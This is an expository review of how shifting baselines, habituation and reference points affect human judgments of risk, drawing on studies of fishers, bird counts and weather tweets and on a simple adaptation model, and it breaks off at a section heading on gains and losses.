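# Shifting baselines and habituation in human judgments of technological risk

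## Baselines, perceived risk and accepted risk

People judge a risk partly by comparing it with a level they already know, such as last year's accident rate, the pollution in the town where they grew up, or the previous version of a machine. Psychologists call this level a reference point, while ecologists and climate scientists more often call it a baseline. When the reference point changes, people's judgment of the risk can change too, even if the danger has not.

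Some technologies become more dangerous in small steps. Each step looks minor compared with the last, so the public or a company may end up living with a level of risk it would have refused if the whole increase had been proposed at once. Some people now have this worry about AI developers, who decide on one release after another. Testing the idea requires clear terms, because "they have got used to the risk" can mean several different things.

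### Actual, perceived and accepted risk

Actual risk is how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, whatever anyone believes about it. Perceived risk is how likely and how bad someone thinks the harm is. Accepted risk is the highest level of risk at which someone still agrees to go ahead.

The *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) defines risk perception as a person's subjective judgement or appraisal of risk, and treats risk acceptance as an attitude of a particular individual or group. It lists several measures of actual risk, such as the expected number of deaths per 100 million hours of exposure, but states that no such measure is the risk itself. Analysts always have to estimate actual risk, and the estimate may be poor for a technology with a short accident record.

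The baseline, the perceived risk and the accepted risk can each change while the other two stay the same. Suppose a woman drives over a mountain pass to work in winter, and the chance of a serious crash on an ordinary morning is 1 in 100,000. She believes the chance is about that, and she would stay at home if she thought it was higher than 1 in 20,000.

- One night meltwater freezes on a bend where she cannot see it. The actual risk jumps. Her estimate and her limit are the same as yesterday.
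- Another week a colleague describes a crash on that road in some detail, and she now puts the chance at 1 in 30,000. The road has not changed and neither has her limit, so she still drives.
- Then her father goes into a hospital on the far side of the pass. To see him she would drive at 1 in 5,000. She thinks exactly what she thought before about the road, and she is right about it.

A driver's decision to set out on an icy morning depends only on the risk she perceives and the risk she accepts. The ice affects her decision only if she knows about it. An observer who sees her driving on worse mornings than she used to cannot tell from her behaviour alone whether she underestimates the danger or accepts more risk.

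Opinion surveys have a related problem, since a fall in public concern could reflect either complacency or a real reduction in danger. Loewenstein and Mather (1990), in *Dynamic processes in risk perception*, addressed this by comparing public concern with objective severity over time for nine social problems, to see how closely concern followed severity. Some comparison of this kind is necessary before anyone can say that a public has become too relaxed, although concern is not quite the same as perceived risk.

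Aven and colleagues define "safe" as "without unacceptable risk". This definition is sensible, but it means that an unsafe plant can become safe without any physical change if the people in charge raise the level of risk they accept.

### Upward drift and justified change

Upward drift is a rise in accepted risk over many small decisions, without new evidence of safety or benefit to justify it. The lack of justification is the most important part of the definition, because people often have good reasons for going ahead with something they once refused.

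Larger benefits can justify accepting more risk. A driver who takes more risk than before to reach a father in hospital is responding to a larger benefit, not to a drifting baseline. The encyclopedia entry *Acceptable Risk* counts a risk as acceptable when its probability is small, when its consequences are slight, or when its benefits, "perceived or real", are great enough for people to take it. Perceived benefits can explain why people accept more risk, but the change is justified only if the benefits are real, or at least supported by good evidence.

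Evidence of safety can lower perceived risk without changing how much risk a person accepts. If the driver fits winter tyres and reads a sound test of them, her perceived risk on an icy morning justifiably falls. She may then drive on mornings when she used to stay at home, even though her limit is still 1 in 20,000. Someone who counted only the mornings she drove would wrongly conclude that she had become more tolerant of risk.

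A rough test for drift is whether the person who set the original limit would accept today's level in a single step, given all of today's evidence about safety and benefits. If so, the change is justified, however gradual it was. The change is drift if she would reject that single step and came to accept today's level only through a series of small ones.

The test has a weakness because the original limit may have been a mistake. People can be too frightened of a new machine, and familiarity may bring the risk they accept closer to a sensible level without anyone having made a proper argument for the change. This still counts as drift under the definition, since nothing justified the rise. A finding of drift therefore shows only that a limit moved without justification. Judging whether the new limit is too high requires an estimate of the actual risk and of the benefits.

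### A model of a moving reference point

A small model shows how drift could happen to people who see the danger perfectly well. It comes from research on happiness. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, review how people get used to good and bad circumstances, and they give a rule that researchers have often used for this. Applied to risk, let L be the actual level of risk in a given year and R the reference point. Each year the reference point closes some fraction a of the distance to last year's level:

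R(t) = R(t−1) + a[L(t−1) − R(t−1)]

The reference point R never moves if a = 0 and always equals last year's level if a = 1. For values in between, R is an average of all past levels that gives more weight to recent years. At a = 0.5, last year's level has a weight of 1/2, the level from the year before has 1/4, and the level from five years ago has 1/32.

In this model, people notice the gap, L − R. Frederick and Loewenstein illustrate this with seven days of something pleasant, such as encyclopedias sold, at a = 0.5. The levels from Monday to Sunday are 3, 5, 12, 4, 5, 5 and 5. Tuesday's 5 follows a history of 3s and feels like +2. Friday's 5 comes two days after the 12 and feels like −1. By Sunday, a 5 feels like only −0.25.

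Now let the risk rise by a fixed amount g every year. The new gap is what remains of the old gap plus the new increase:

gap(t) = (1 − a) × gap(t−1) + g

The gap stops changing when the amount that adaptation removes, a × gap, equals the amount that growth adds, g. It therefore settles at g/a, which does not depend on L, so the gap stays the same even if the risk climbs for a century.

Suppose that g = 1 and a = 0.5, that L and R both start at zero, and that people raise the alarm when the gap reaches 3. The highest level they will accept without alarm is then R + 3.

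| Year | Actual risk L | Reference point R | Gap L − R | Highest level accepted, R + 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 4.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.06 | 1.94 | 6.06 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 11.00 |

The gap approaches 2 but never reaches 3, so the alarm never sounds. A single jump from 0 to 10 in year 1 would create a gap of 10 and sound it at once. The gradual rise also brings the actual risk to 10 units by year 10, but nobody objects. If people had kept their reference point at zero, the alarm would have sounded in year 3. The last column shows accepted risk drifting upward from 3 to 11, although people have learned nothing new about safety or benefits.

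The same arithmetic shows that whether the alarm sounds depends on how fast the risk rises and how fast people adapt. With these values, any steady rise of up to 1.5 units a year passes without alarm. If people adapt half as fast (a = 0.25), the gap approaches 4 instead of 2, and the alarm sounds in year 5. Even the alarm after a sudden jump is short. After the jump of 10, the gap runs 10, 5, 2.5, so people who have not acted within two years no longer feel that they need to.

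### Where the model stops working

The gap stays flat only if the risk grows by the same amount every year. If the risk grows by a constant percentage, the yearly increase gets larger, and so does the gap. With L = R = 1 at the start, growth of 20 percent a year and a = 0.5, the gap approaches a fixed share of the current level. That share is r/(r + a), where r is the growth rate, or about 29 percent. The gap reaches 3 in year 13, when L is about 10.7, so adaptation delays the alarm in this example but does not prevent it.

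This changes again if people judge ratios instead of differences, so that a step from 10 to 12 feels like a step from 1 to 1.2. Frederick and Loewenstein explain that the psychologist Harry Helson, who in the 1940s was one of the first to propose a quantitative model of adaptation, assumed that the felt size of a stimulus follows the logarithm of its physical size. With logarithms in the updating rule, the ratio of L to R settles at (1 + r) raised to the power 1/a, which is 1.44 in the example. An alarm set to sound when the risk is double the reference point would then never sound, even though the risk grows exponentially. The model therefore can't be used to predict how people will judge fast-growing risks until we know whether they compare differences or ratios.

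There are other reasons for caution. The rule describes feelings about income, noise and prison cells, and carrying it over to judgments of risk is an assumption. Even on its home ground it has critics, and Frederick and Loewenstein report a good number of complications:

- Extreme or memorable events can hold a reference point in place for decades. Russian émigrés who lost their fortunes in 1917 apparently went on measuring their lives against the old wealth, which no average weighted towards recent years would predict. A remembered disaster might do the same for a risk.
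- The speed of adaptation may depend on direction. One proposal is that people adapt faster to improvements than to deteriorations. If this holds for danger, a is smaller when risk is rising, the gap is wider, and drift is harder to produce.
- Expectations matter as well as history. One set of estimates, from British data on what income people call sufficient, gave a weight of 0.16 to last year's income, 0.75 to this year's and 0.09 to next year's. People who expect a risk to grow may move their reference point in advance.
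- Averages may be the wrong summary altogether. In Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, people judge a case by its place between the extremes and by its rank. A salesman who has earned $0, $95, $100, $100 and $90 should be pleased with the $90 on the first count (the midpoint is $50) and displeased on the second (the median is $95).
- Some repeated experiences get worse, as with a disliked roommate. This is sensitization, and the model has no room for it.

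Frederick and Loewenstein distinguish two ways of getting used to something: a shift in the level that feels neutral, and desensitization, which is a weaker response to differences of any size. In their example, a new prisoner finds a seven-foot cell and a nine-foot cell equally terrible next to freedom. Once his reference point has shifted to prison life, he badly wants the bigger cell, whereas a desensitized prisoner does not care much about either.

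In the model, desensitization means multiplying the gap by some number below 1. At 0.25, the sudden jump of 10 registers as 2.5 and no longer triggers the alarm. With a reference point fixed at zero, the alarm comes in year 12 instead of year 3. People whose reference point has merely shifted will still react to a jump, and reminding them of the old level may be enough, though it may not be for people who are desensitized.

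### Do small steps really get past people?

There is decent evidence that recent context changes people's judgments. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed participants 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer after the first 200 trials, participants began to call purplish dots blue. The same thing happened when participants sorted 800 faces into threats and non-threats, and when they approved or rejected 240 research proposals on ethical grounds. In the dot experiments, neither telling people that the change was coming nor paying them to be consistent removed the effect. One of the researchers suggests in Undark's *Why Our Brains Constantly Create New Threats* that people may compare each new face with an average of the faces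 they have just seen, which is close to the model above.

For upward drift in risk, the important case is the one in which bad instances become common and people stop counting the milder ones. Levari and colleagues found this effect, but they tested it only with dots. In their experiments with threatening faces and unethical proposals, the bad instances only became rarer. People also counted more dots as blue when blue dots became rare abruptly, so the results don't support the idea that people overlook a danger because it changes gradually.

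The evidence on that idea is weak. Gino and Bazerman (2009) tested it directly in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, using four laboratory studies in which participants acted as watchdogs over other people's honesty. Participants were less likely to object when behaviour got worse gradually than when it got worse abruptly. But in a February 2025 note on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors record where the data in their joint papers came from, Bazerman writes that he does not stand by the paper's claims. He says he took part in a direct replication of a representative study, and that it did not confirm the original result.

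*The Slippery-Slope Effect*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a different experiment, in which people cheated at double the rate of the other groups when their opportunities to cheat started small and grew. That study tested people's own honesty, so it is weak evidence of how much danger they will accept from a machine. The model's arithmetic is sound, but it shows only what would happen if people's reference points behaved as the model assumes.

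Several processes could move R or dull the response to the gap. People forget earlier conditions or never knew them (shifting baseline syndrome), they compare against the current state or the first number they heard, their emotions weaken with repetition (habituation), they stop attending to repeated warnings, and they treat near misses and years without accidents as proof of safety. These processes differ in cause, speed and remedy. Getting used to a repeated sound takes minutes, while losing the memory of earlier conditions takes a generation. An archive of old measurements can correct mistaken beliefs about the past, but it will do little for someone who no longer notices warnings.

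## Shifting baseline syndrome and the loss of past conditions from memory

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly published a one-page essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, about a mistake he saw in his own profession. Fisheries scientists tended to treat the stocks at the start of their careers as undamaged and measured later losses from there. When the next cohort began work, the stocks had fallen further, and the newcomers took that lower level as their baseline. Each cohort could therefore be right about the losses it had watched and still miss most of the total decline.

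People observed shifting baselines before the term existed. *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept* (Alleway, Klein and colleagues, 2023) quotes H. C. Dannevig, an Australian fisheries superintendent who reported in 1903 on whether fishers thought the supply of Murray cod was unchanged or falling. He remarked on how evenly opinion changed from the younger men to the older.

Later researchers separated two mechanisms. In generational amnesia, young people never saw the earlier conditions, and nobody passes the knowledge on. In personal amnesia, people who did see them forget, and come to believe that things were always as they are now. In the model of a moving reference point, personal amnesia changes each person's R, whereas generational amnesia can shift the average without changing anyone's R, as people with the old reference point retire or die.

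Sarah Papworth and colleagues proposed a test for shifting baseline syndrome in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2009). The test requires that conditions have changed and that people's perceptions differ in the way the mechanism predicts. If the cause is generational amnesia, older or more experienced people should describe the past more accurately than younger ones. If it is personal amnesia, some people who lived through the change should describe the past as if it were the present.

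### Fishers' memories

The best-known evidence comes from Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had declined steeply over about 60 years. Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) surveyed 108 fishers from three generations. Old fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as young fishers did. On their best day ever, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as young fishers had on theirs. Few young fishers realised that large species had ever been common.

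Generational amnesia predicts this pattern. The pattern is not evidence for or against personal amnesia, since the researchers compared generations and did not check what any individual had forgotten. Soga and Gaston (2018), in *Shifting baseline syndrome*, list similar age differences among fishers in Indonesia and Tanzania and among villagers in the Bolivian Amazon and Alaska. In a Brazilian example from *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*, 73 percent of the older beach seine fishers recognised one shark species as overexploited, while beginners mistakenly believed it was naturally rare in the area.

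In *Species changes are being misperceived*, Munteanu, Sousa-Silva and colleagues object to much of this literature on the grounds that older people have simply lived through more change. A fisher with forty years at sea has had more time to watch a species disappear than one with five. He has also had many more days on which to set a personal record, so his best catch would probably be larger even if the stocks had never fallen. This could explain part of a 25-fold difference, but hardly all of it.

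The first half of Papworth's test is also harder to pass than it looks. Soga and Gaston say that fishery resources in the upper Gulf fell by at least 60 percent over 50 years. The same figure appears in *Shifting environmental and cognitive baselines in the upper Gulf of California* (2008), where it is based on the knowledge of 49 local fishers, so using it to check fishers' memories would be circular. Independent records sometimes support those memories. In another Brazilian fishing village, *Telling the same story* found that fishers' accounts and landing data both showed large, valuable species being replaced by cheaper, more abundant ones.

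### Checking memory against bird counts

Birds are more convenient for this purpose because volunteers and scientists have counted them for decades. Papworth and colleagues asked 50 residents of Cherry Burton, a village in Yorkshire, to name the three most common local birds in 2006 and 20 years earlier. According to Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009), young and old were equally accurate about the present, but older residents were more accurate about the past. Their equal accuracy about the present makes it less likely that the older residents just knew more about birds. Older residents were also better at judging the direction of change for three of the four species surveyed (house sparrow, starling and wood pigeon, but not blue tit).

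There were also signs of personal amnesia. Residents who thought nothing had changed tended to name today's common birds when they described the past. But the study was small, and only one of the three most common birds had changed. In the earlier period they were wood pigeon, feral pigeon and starling, and by 2006 blackbird had replaced feral pigeon.

Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, tested the idea on a larger scale by comparing 330 people's answers to an online questionnaire about 10 UK bird species with long-term national records. Older participants' perceptions of past conditions matched the records more closely, which is evidence for generational amnesia. Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020) reports that only a few participants showed personal amnesia,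 meaning that they knew current bird numbers well but remembered no change.

Knowledge of birds may explain some of the age difference. In *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, a doctoral thesis that adds data from Finland, Jones (2021) found that people's perceptions of how common each species was tended to match the records better if they could recognise more species or had more years of birdwatching. Jones also found that the link with age weakens when everyone in a sample has lived through a similar amount of change, and that a study may then need up to 45 percent more participants to detect it. A null result from such a sample is therefore weak evidence against the syndrome.

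One of two null results comes from environmental managers on land, the counterparts of the fisheries scientists Pauly was worried about. In *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?*, Jones and her co-workers compared more and less experienced people on UK nature reserves. They asked about the current, maximum and target numbers of six bird species and found no significant effect of experience on any of the answers. A larger sample might have revealed an effect, but their power analysis suggested that it would be too small to matter in practice.

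The other is the Black Forest study by Munteanu and colleagues, who surveyed 311 people in 2023 and early 2024. Respondents judged how eight kinds of tree and ten kinds of bird had changed since they were 18, and the researchers compared each answer with forestry statistics or bird population estimates for the same years. Only 34 percent of the 4,095 judgments were accurate. In 29 percent, the records showed a change but the respondent reported none, which the researchers call change blindness. In another 1,110 judgments, the respondent saw a change but got its size or direction wrong. That is 27 percent of the total, although the paper's text gives 22 percent.

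Age made almost no difference, though people over 60 were, if anything, slightly more likely to miss a change. This suggests that living through a change does not reliably make people aware of it. It doesn't refute generational amnesia, because nobody had to judge conditions from before their own adult life. The study also measures inattention and personal amnesia together, since someone who never noticed the blackbirds multiplying has not forgotten it. It is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and the respondents were volunteers who may have cared more about nature than most people do.

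Respondents in the Black Forest study noticed declines better than increases, which doesn't fit the usual account of shifting baselines. Blackbird numbers had more than tripled since the 1960s, yet people still tended to report no change. But respondents said they liked nearly all the species, so for most of them every increase was also an improvement. The study therefore can't separate people's response to the direction of a change from their response to things getting better or worse. A rising risk is both an increase and a deterioration, so we can't infer from this finding that people would notice one.

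### Do shifted baselines feed on themselves?

Soga and Gaston propose three causes of the syndrome. The first is missing data: most European biodiversity monitoring began late in the twentieth century, when human pressure was already more than half its present level. The second is that people, especially children, spend less time in nature and so form fewer memories of it. The third is that fewer people can identify plants and animals, and someone who can't tell a pipit from a sparrow won't notice if pipits disappear.

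They then describe feedback loops through which the syndrome could make itself worse:

- People who compare the environment with an already degraded baseline see further damage as minor. They have less reason to oppose it, so more damage follows and the baseline falls again.
- People's idea of a healthy environment changes, and this affects which repairs they support. In north-central Arizona, where a century of excluding fire had made the pine forests much denser, rural residents were less willing to accept thinning. The researchers who surveyed them inferred that they had got used to dense forest.
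- Officials set targets from recent data, meet them and become satisfied. On the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, which people have exploited since before the sixteenth century, conservation targets came only from present-day data.

The argument that shifting baselines raise accepted risk depends on a false picture of the past making people more tolerant in the present. Most of the studies above don't test this link. They measure what people believe about the past, and the greater tolerance is inferred. Jones and colleagues did test it, and found that older participants saw a greater need for conservation of three declining species. This is an association in a single survey, and older people might favour conservation for other reasons. In work on fisheries, McClenachan and Neal (2023) also found that people's perceptions of the past shape what they want for future ecosystems, but that trust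 in institutions and access to fishing affect the link.

None of these surveys followed a community for long enough to see whether greater tolerance led to more damage, so the loops remain a plausible hypothesis. Alleway and colleagues accept that baselines vary over time, but say the field lacks evidence on why they shift systematically and why the shifts go unnoticed. They also warn about the reverse mistake, in which people judge the present against a pristine past that never existed.

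### The illusion of moral decline

Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) documented a case of this reverse mistake in *The illusion of moral decline*. Using archival surveys and new studies, they found that people in at least 60 countries believe morality is declining, and have believed it for at least 70 years. Yet in surveys, people's ratings of their contemporaries' morality did not fall over time.

Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that two biases combine to produce the illusion of moral decline. People seek out and attend to bad news about others, and the media supply plenty of it, so the present looks bad. Bad memories fade faster than good ones or become less painful, so the past looks better than it was. Clearer Thinking's *Replication of a study from "The illusion of moral decline"* gave one of the studies the highest score for replicability, though that study was about people's belief in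 moral decline, not whether the decline was real.

A slow, steady moral decline would also produce flat survey answers if people judge their neighbours against a standard that moves with recent behaviour, just as a steadily rising risk produced a flat gap in the model. Separately, a post on the blog Just the Social Facts (2026) criticizes the paper for using a Bayesian analysis to claim positive evidence that nothing changed. It also notes that Americans' views of the country's morals were more positive in the last months of 2001 than in the first, so the answers can at least respond to events.

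Counting behaviour avoids the problem of moving standards. In Harvard Gazette's *Moral breakdown is a fake problem* (2023), Mastroianni cites a meta-analysis of 511 laboratory experiments, which found that cooperation rose by about 10 percentage points over roughly six decades. He told PsyPost, in *Psychologists have identified a pervasive illusion*, that participants in one of his own studies thought it had fallen by about 10 points, even though a correct estimate earned a bonus. Cooperation in economic games is a narrow measure of morality, but it is firmer evidence than opinion against the illusion of moral decline.

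A person who says that things used to be better may be remembering a real loss or inventing one. This is true of the old fishers too, and it is the main reason studies without independent records prove so little. It is also true of people who say a technology used to be safer. After years of bad press, they may believe it has become more dangerous when it hasn't.

### Technologies that change within years

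In The Solutions Journal, Pauly later extended his idea from fish stocks to how each generation judges the state of the world and society. But generational replacement is mostly too slow to shift the baseline for a technology that changes within years. If adult life lasts about 60 years, only about 8 percent of adults are new after five years, so nearly everyone who judges the latest version was already an adult when the earlier ones came out.

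Staff turnover is much faster. If a company loses and replaces a fifth of its employees each year, and everyone is equally likely to leave, the share of original staff after n years is 0.8 to the power n, or 51 percent after three years and 33 percent after five. By then, most of the people deciding on a new product would know the original safety limit only from documents or colleagues. This is close to what Pauly described, since his generations were cohorts of scientists starting their careers.

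The study of reserve managers comes closest to testing this, and it found no effect of experience. Bird counts and management plans may preserve information about past conditions that individuals lack, in which case turnover would do more harm in organisations that keep poor records. This is a guess, and none of these studies measured turnover.

Personal amnesia doesn't depend on generational turnover, and the Black Forest results suggest that people often misjudge changes within their own adult lives. But the bird and fish studies mostly concern changes over decades and don't show how quickly one person's sense of normal shifts. Research on how people adapt to unusual weather gives a better idea of the speed.

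## How quickly people come to see changed weather as normal

Weather is convenient for measuring how fast people's sense of normal shifts, because thermometers record what happened and people discuss it in public. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) studied 2.18 billion tweets that 12.8 million people in the continental United States posted between March 2014 and November 2016. They used the number of tweets containing weather words in each county and week as a measure of how remarkable people found the weather.

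### How tweets reveal a baseline

The researchers inferred what temperatures residents considered normal by comparing counties with different temperature histories, rather than by asking people directly. Since the 1980s, some counties had warmed a lot at certain times of year, while others had hardly warmed or had cooled. A week in March could therefore be equally unusual by 1981–1990 standards in two counties, even though only one of them had been having such weeks for years. If people in that county tweeted less about the weather than people in the other, their recent experience had presumably changed what they expected.

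The comparison allowed for rain, humidity, cloud cover, the number of Twitter users, regional seasons and nationwide changes from year to year. The result therefore comes from differences in local temperature history, and a nationwide fall in weather tweets would not produce it. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* (Hyde and Albarracín, 2023) incorrectly describes the result as a fall in conversation about heat over the course of the study.

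People tweeted most about cold when the season was cold anyway, and about heat when it was hot anyway. In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3°C below the 1980s average drew extra tweets at first. In counties that had had such weeks for more than five years in a row, it no longer did. Temperatures from two to eight years earlier weakened the reaction, and those from two to four years earlier mattered most. From this Moore and colleagues derived a formula for the baseline:

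B(y) = w₂T(y−2) + w₃T(y−3) + … + w₈T(y−8)

B(y) is the temperature people expect in a given week of year y, and T(y−k) is the temperature in the same week k years before. The weights w add up to 1, and each is proportional to how strongly that year's temperature offset the reaction to the current year's. People's baseline is therefore only a few years old, whereas official climate normals average over 30 years. The reaction faded even faster in hot, humid weeks. The researchers built the formula from the cold weeks because the hot-week sample was smaller and its estimates less precise.

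In their data, people in counties that had recently warmed tweeted less about warm weather but more about cold weather. This looks like a shift in their reference point, because desensitized people would have reacted less to both. An earlier statistical study of more than 12,000 American survey respondents fits the same explanation. One of its researchers, Kaufmann, suggests in CleanTechnica's *Nice Weather May Be Playing Tricks On Your Mind About Climate Change* (2017) that cold days now feel colder than they are because people compare them with an average that has warmed.

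### Why large warming may seem small

Steady warming leaves a constant gap between the weather and the baseline, as in the earlier model of a moving reference point. The gap equals the yearly rise multiplied by the average age of the weather that forms the baseline. For example, if temperatures rise by 0.05°C a year and the average age is four years, the gap is 0.2°C. Measured against a fixed baseline, the same warming would reach 4°C after 80 years.

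Moore and colleagues compared projected temperatures with people's shifting expectations, using 40 runs of a climate model under a high-emissions scenario, RCP 8.5. The United States gets much hotter over the century relative to 1981–2010, but the typical year is only slightly warmer than people expect because their baseline moves too. Natural variation is large enough that, on average, 26 percent of years are cooler than expected.

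This projection assumes that people in 2090 will form expectations the way Twitter users did in 2014–2016. It also applies a rule estimated from cold weeks to temperatures higher than any in the data. The researchers concede that people's bodies may respond differently to such heat. Their results concern average temperatures, and they think storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to.

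Sudden events get attention. *Hurricanes Increase Climate Change Conversations on Twitter* (2023) reports that after the costliest hurricanes, tweets about climate change from the affected area rose by up to 200 percent. YPCCC's *What prompts search engine interest in climate change?* reports that search interest was higher than expected in the American Northeast when smoke from Canadian wildfires covered it in June 2023, but not in the South, which had less smoke. Neither result shows whether attention fades as such events are repeated.

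### Ceasing to notice and ceasing to be harmed

Moore and colleagues tested whether people stop tweeting about unusual temperatures because they have adapted and the weather no longer bothers them. They scored the mood of all tweets that did not mention weather, using two automatic measures of positive and negative language. Unusual cold in cold weeks and unusual heat in hot, humid weeks both made the language more negative. The effect persisted after five to ten years of continuous exposure, long after people had stopped remarking on the weather.

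Surprise depends on the gap between the weather and what people expect, and it disappears once their expectations adjust. Harm can depend on the temperature itself, so it may continue after people stop being surprised. The volume of public comment is therefore a misleading measure of whether the problem has been solved.

The evidence for continuing harm is weaker than the evidence for fading surprise. The study found no sign of adaptation, but this doesn't show there was none, and the language of tweets is only a rough guide to how people feel. The restriction to humid places also excluded hot, dry states such as Texas and Arizona, where many people have air conditioning and adaptation seems most likely. Including these states made the initial reaction to heat smaller and the later estimates very uncertain.

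*Unequal impacts of rising temperatures on global human sentiment* (Wang, Guetta-Jeanrenaud and colleagues, 2025) extended the work on mood to more than 1.2 billion posts from 157 countries. Temperatures above 35°C made posts more negative, by about 25 percent in lower-income countries and about 8 percent in richer ones, according to *Study links rising temperatures and declining moods* (Dizikes, 2025). Money may therefore protect people to some extent. In cooler regions, moderate warming could improve mood. The researchers also projected that high temperatures would worsen emotional well-being by 2.3 percent by 2100, even with some adaptation. But all the posts came from 2019, so the study can't show whether the same people's moods recover over several years of heat.

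### Do people know that it has warmed?

Someone can find today's heat unremarkable and still know that summers used to be cooler, so tweets can't be used to tell whether people have forgotten the old weather (personal amnesia) or just no longer find the new weather worth mentioning.

*Do pastoral and agro-pastoral perceptions align with observed climate extremes?* compared the answers of 198 respondents in Pakistan with weather records from 1980 to 2022. About 83 percent correctly said that temperatures had risen, and 88 percent correctly said that floods had become more frequent. Only 25 percent were right about the frequency of dry spells, which most people overestimated. The accurate answers about heat and floods may partly reflect a general belief that everything was getting worse, which would also explain the errors about dry spells. Still, most respondents evidently thought that the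 climate had changed.

In *On people's perceptions of climate change and its impacts in a hotspot*, which compared people's impressions of winter cold with records at three altitudes, the results were mixed:

- In the midlands, most people correctly reported that winters had become less cold.
- In the lowlands, the records showed no clear trend, and survey answers split almost evenly between less cold, more cold and no change.
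- In the highlands, people reported more winter cold, although it had declined over 37 years. But cold days and nights had become more frequent there, which may explain the answer. Some of the highland records were also missing.

Weather records can help people compare current weather with years they don't remember. Hyde and Albarracín studied days that were hotter than the same calendar date in any year since 1949. People can't feel that a day is a record, so they must learn it from the news or from each other. Among 1,605 Americans, those whose county had more record days in 2022 were more likely to say that excessive heat was getting worse, even after allowing for how hot the year had been. The effect was small. The average respondent's 7.2 record days corresponded to a difference of about 0.06 points on a five-point scale. The effect did not extend to belief in climate change.

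### Does getting used to heat reduce support for action?

A tweet about the weather mainly shows that someone found it novel. People who are deeply worried about climate change may not tweet about the fifth warm March in a row. Media organisations posted less than 5 percent of the tweets, but they could still influence the rest, because readers may have less reason to mention repeated heat if editors lose interest in it. Moore and colleagues did find that belief in climate change across counties was related to temperatures measured against the moving baseline, even after they allowed for total warming since the 1980s. They call this an initial result, and it compares counties rather than following the same people over time.

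Public alarm may be low because people have enjoyed much of the warming, such as milder winters, rather than because they have got used to it. Lab Manager's *Recent Warmer Winters May Be Cooling Climate Change Concern, Researchers Conclude* reports Egan and Mullin's finding that the January maximum temperatures Americans experienced rose by 1.04°F per decade between 1974 and 2013.

Climate concern rose during years when, on this account, people were getting used to the warming. Gärtner and Schoen (2021) note that climate change had become a top political issue in many Western democracies and that more voters supported climate protection. Opinion also depends heavily on things other than local temperature. Thomas-Walters, Goldberg and colleagues, in *Communicating the Impact of Climate Change on Extreme Weather*, cite research showing that ideology and party predict Americans' climate beliefs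 better than experience of extreme weather does. In their own experiment with over 10,000 people in three countries, short messages linking extreme weather to climate change raised belief in the link by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. The messages also increased worry but had limited effect on support for policies.

The effect of unusual weather on opinion also depends on the economy. *Climate Change Salience, Economic Insecurity, and Support for Mitigation Policies* (2022) found that, in British surveys, unusual heat reduced support for cutting emissions in 2012–2013, when unemployment was high, but not in 2018–2019, when it was low. Support fell mainly among groups that included workers in carbon-intensive industries, who presumably feared for their jobs.

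*Come Rain or Shine* (Sansone, 2026) comes closest to testing whether repeated exposure lowers concern, because it follows the same people in a large British survey. Extreme heat raised concern by about 3 percent of its average level, but the effect faded within two to three months. Climate concern generally rose over about six years, but it rose about 2 points less on a 100-point scale among people with the most exposure to unusual heat than among comparable people with none.

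People getting used to heat would produce this pattern, but Sansone explains it differently. The short-term rise came mainly from people who had been less concerned, and the long-term shortfall came mainly from homeowners and people who had been more concerned. He suggests that people with the most at stake reinterpret bad news to reduce their anxiety. His study is a working paper, and it measures belief, which does not directly show how much risk people will accept.

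Another panel study gives reason to doubt any single result of this kind. In University at Buffalo's *How to Prove Anything with the Weather* (2026), Quoß and Rudolph describe interviewing almost 3,000 Swiss residents before and after two record-breaking summers. They ran the same analysis with 34 established definitions of extreme weather. Thirty-one definitions showed no significant effect on support for stricter climate policy, two showed a small increase and one a small decrease. A researcher could therefore report an increase, a decrease or no effect by choosing the definition afterwards. People with more exposure did not perceive the weather as more extreme, possibly because everyone in a small country follows the same news.

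To show that getting used to warming lowers support for action, researchers would have to follow the same people for several years and record both what weather they consider normal and which policies they support. They would also have to define unusual weather in advance. Among people facing the same heat today, those who have had more of it recently would have to support action less, and the difference would have to come from their changed sense of normal rather than from better protection against heat. Researchers could also run an experiment in which they remind some participants of the older climate and check whether their support recovers. Sansone's study has repeated interviews and varied exposure, but it doesn't measure what people consider normal.

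### Years or repetitions

Moore and colleagues found that people's expectations of the weather adjusted in about five years, far too quickly for generational replacement to be the cause. This speed is the most useful finding for technologies that change within years. Even so, if people judged a technology against a baseline with an average age of four years, they would still notice a large gap when the technology changed greatly in one.

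But the weather data can't distinguish the effect of five years passing from the effect of five repetitions, because the study compared each week with the same week in earlier years. If repetition matters more than elapsed time, people might take less than half a year to get used to something they encounter every month.

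## Reference points, anchoring and status quo bias

People's starting point can change how they judge a risk even when they have had no time to forget the past or adapt to the present. Suppose a town council is deciding whether to renew a chemical plant's permit. The starting point could affect its decision in four ways:

- The councillors give more weight to jobs the town would lose by closing the plant than they gave to the same jobs as a benefit of opening it (loss aversion).
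- They prefer to keep the plant because it is already there (status quo bias).
- The operator says the yearly chance of a serious accident is 1 in 10,000, and this number pulls the councillors' own estimates towards it (anchoring).
- They have just read about three worse plants, so this one looks fairly safe (contrast with recent cases).

Anchoring and contrast change perceived risk, or how dangerous the plant seems. Loss aversion and status quo bias can change the decision even if all the councillors agree about the danger.

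### Gains and losses

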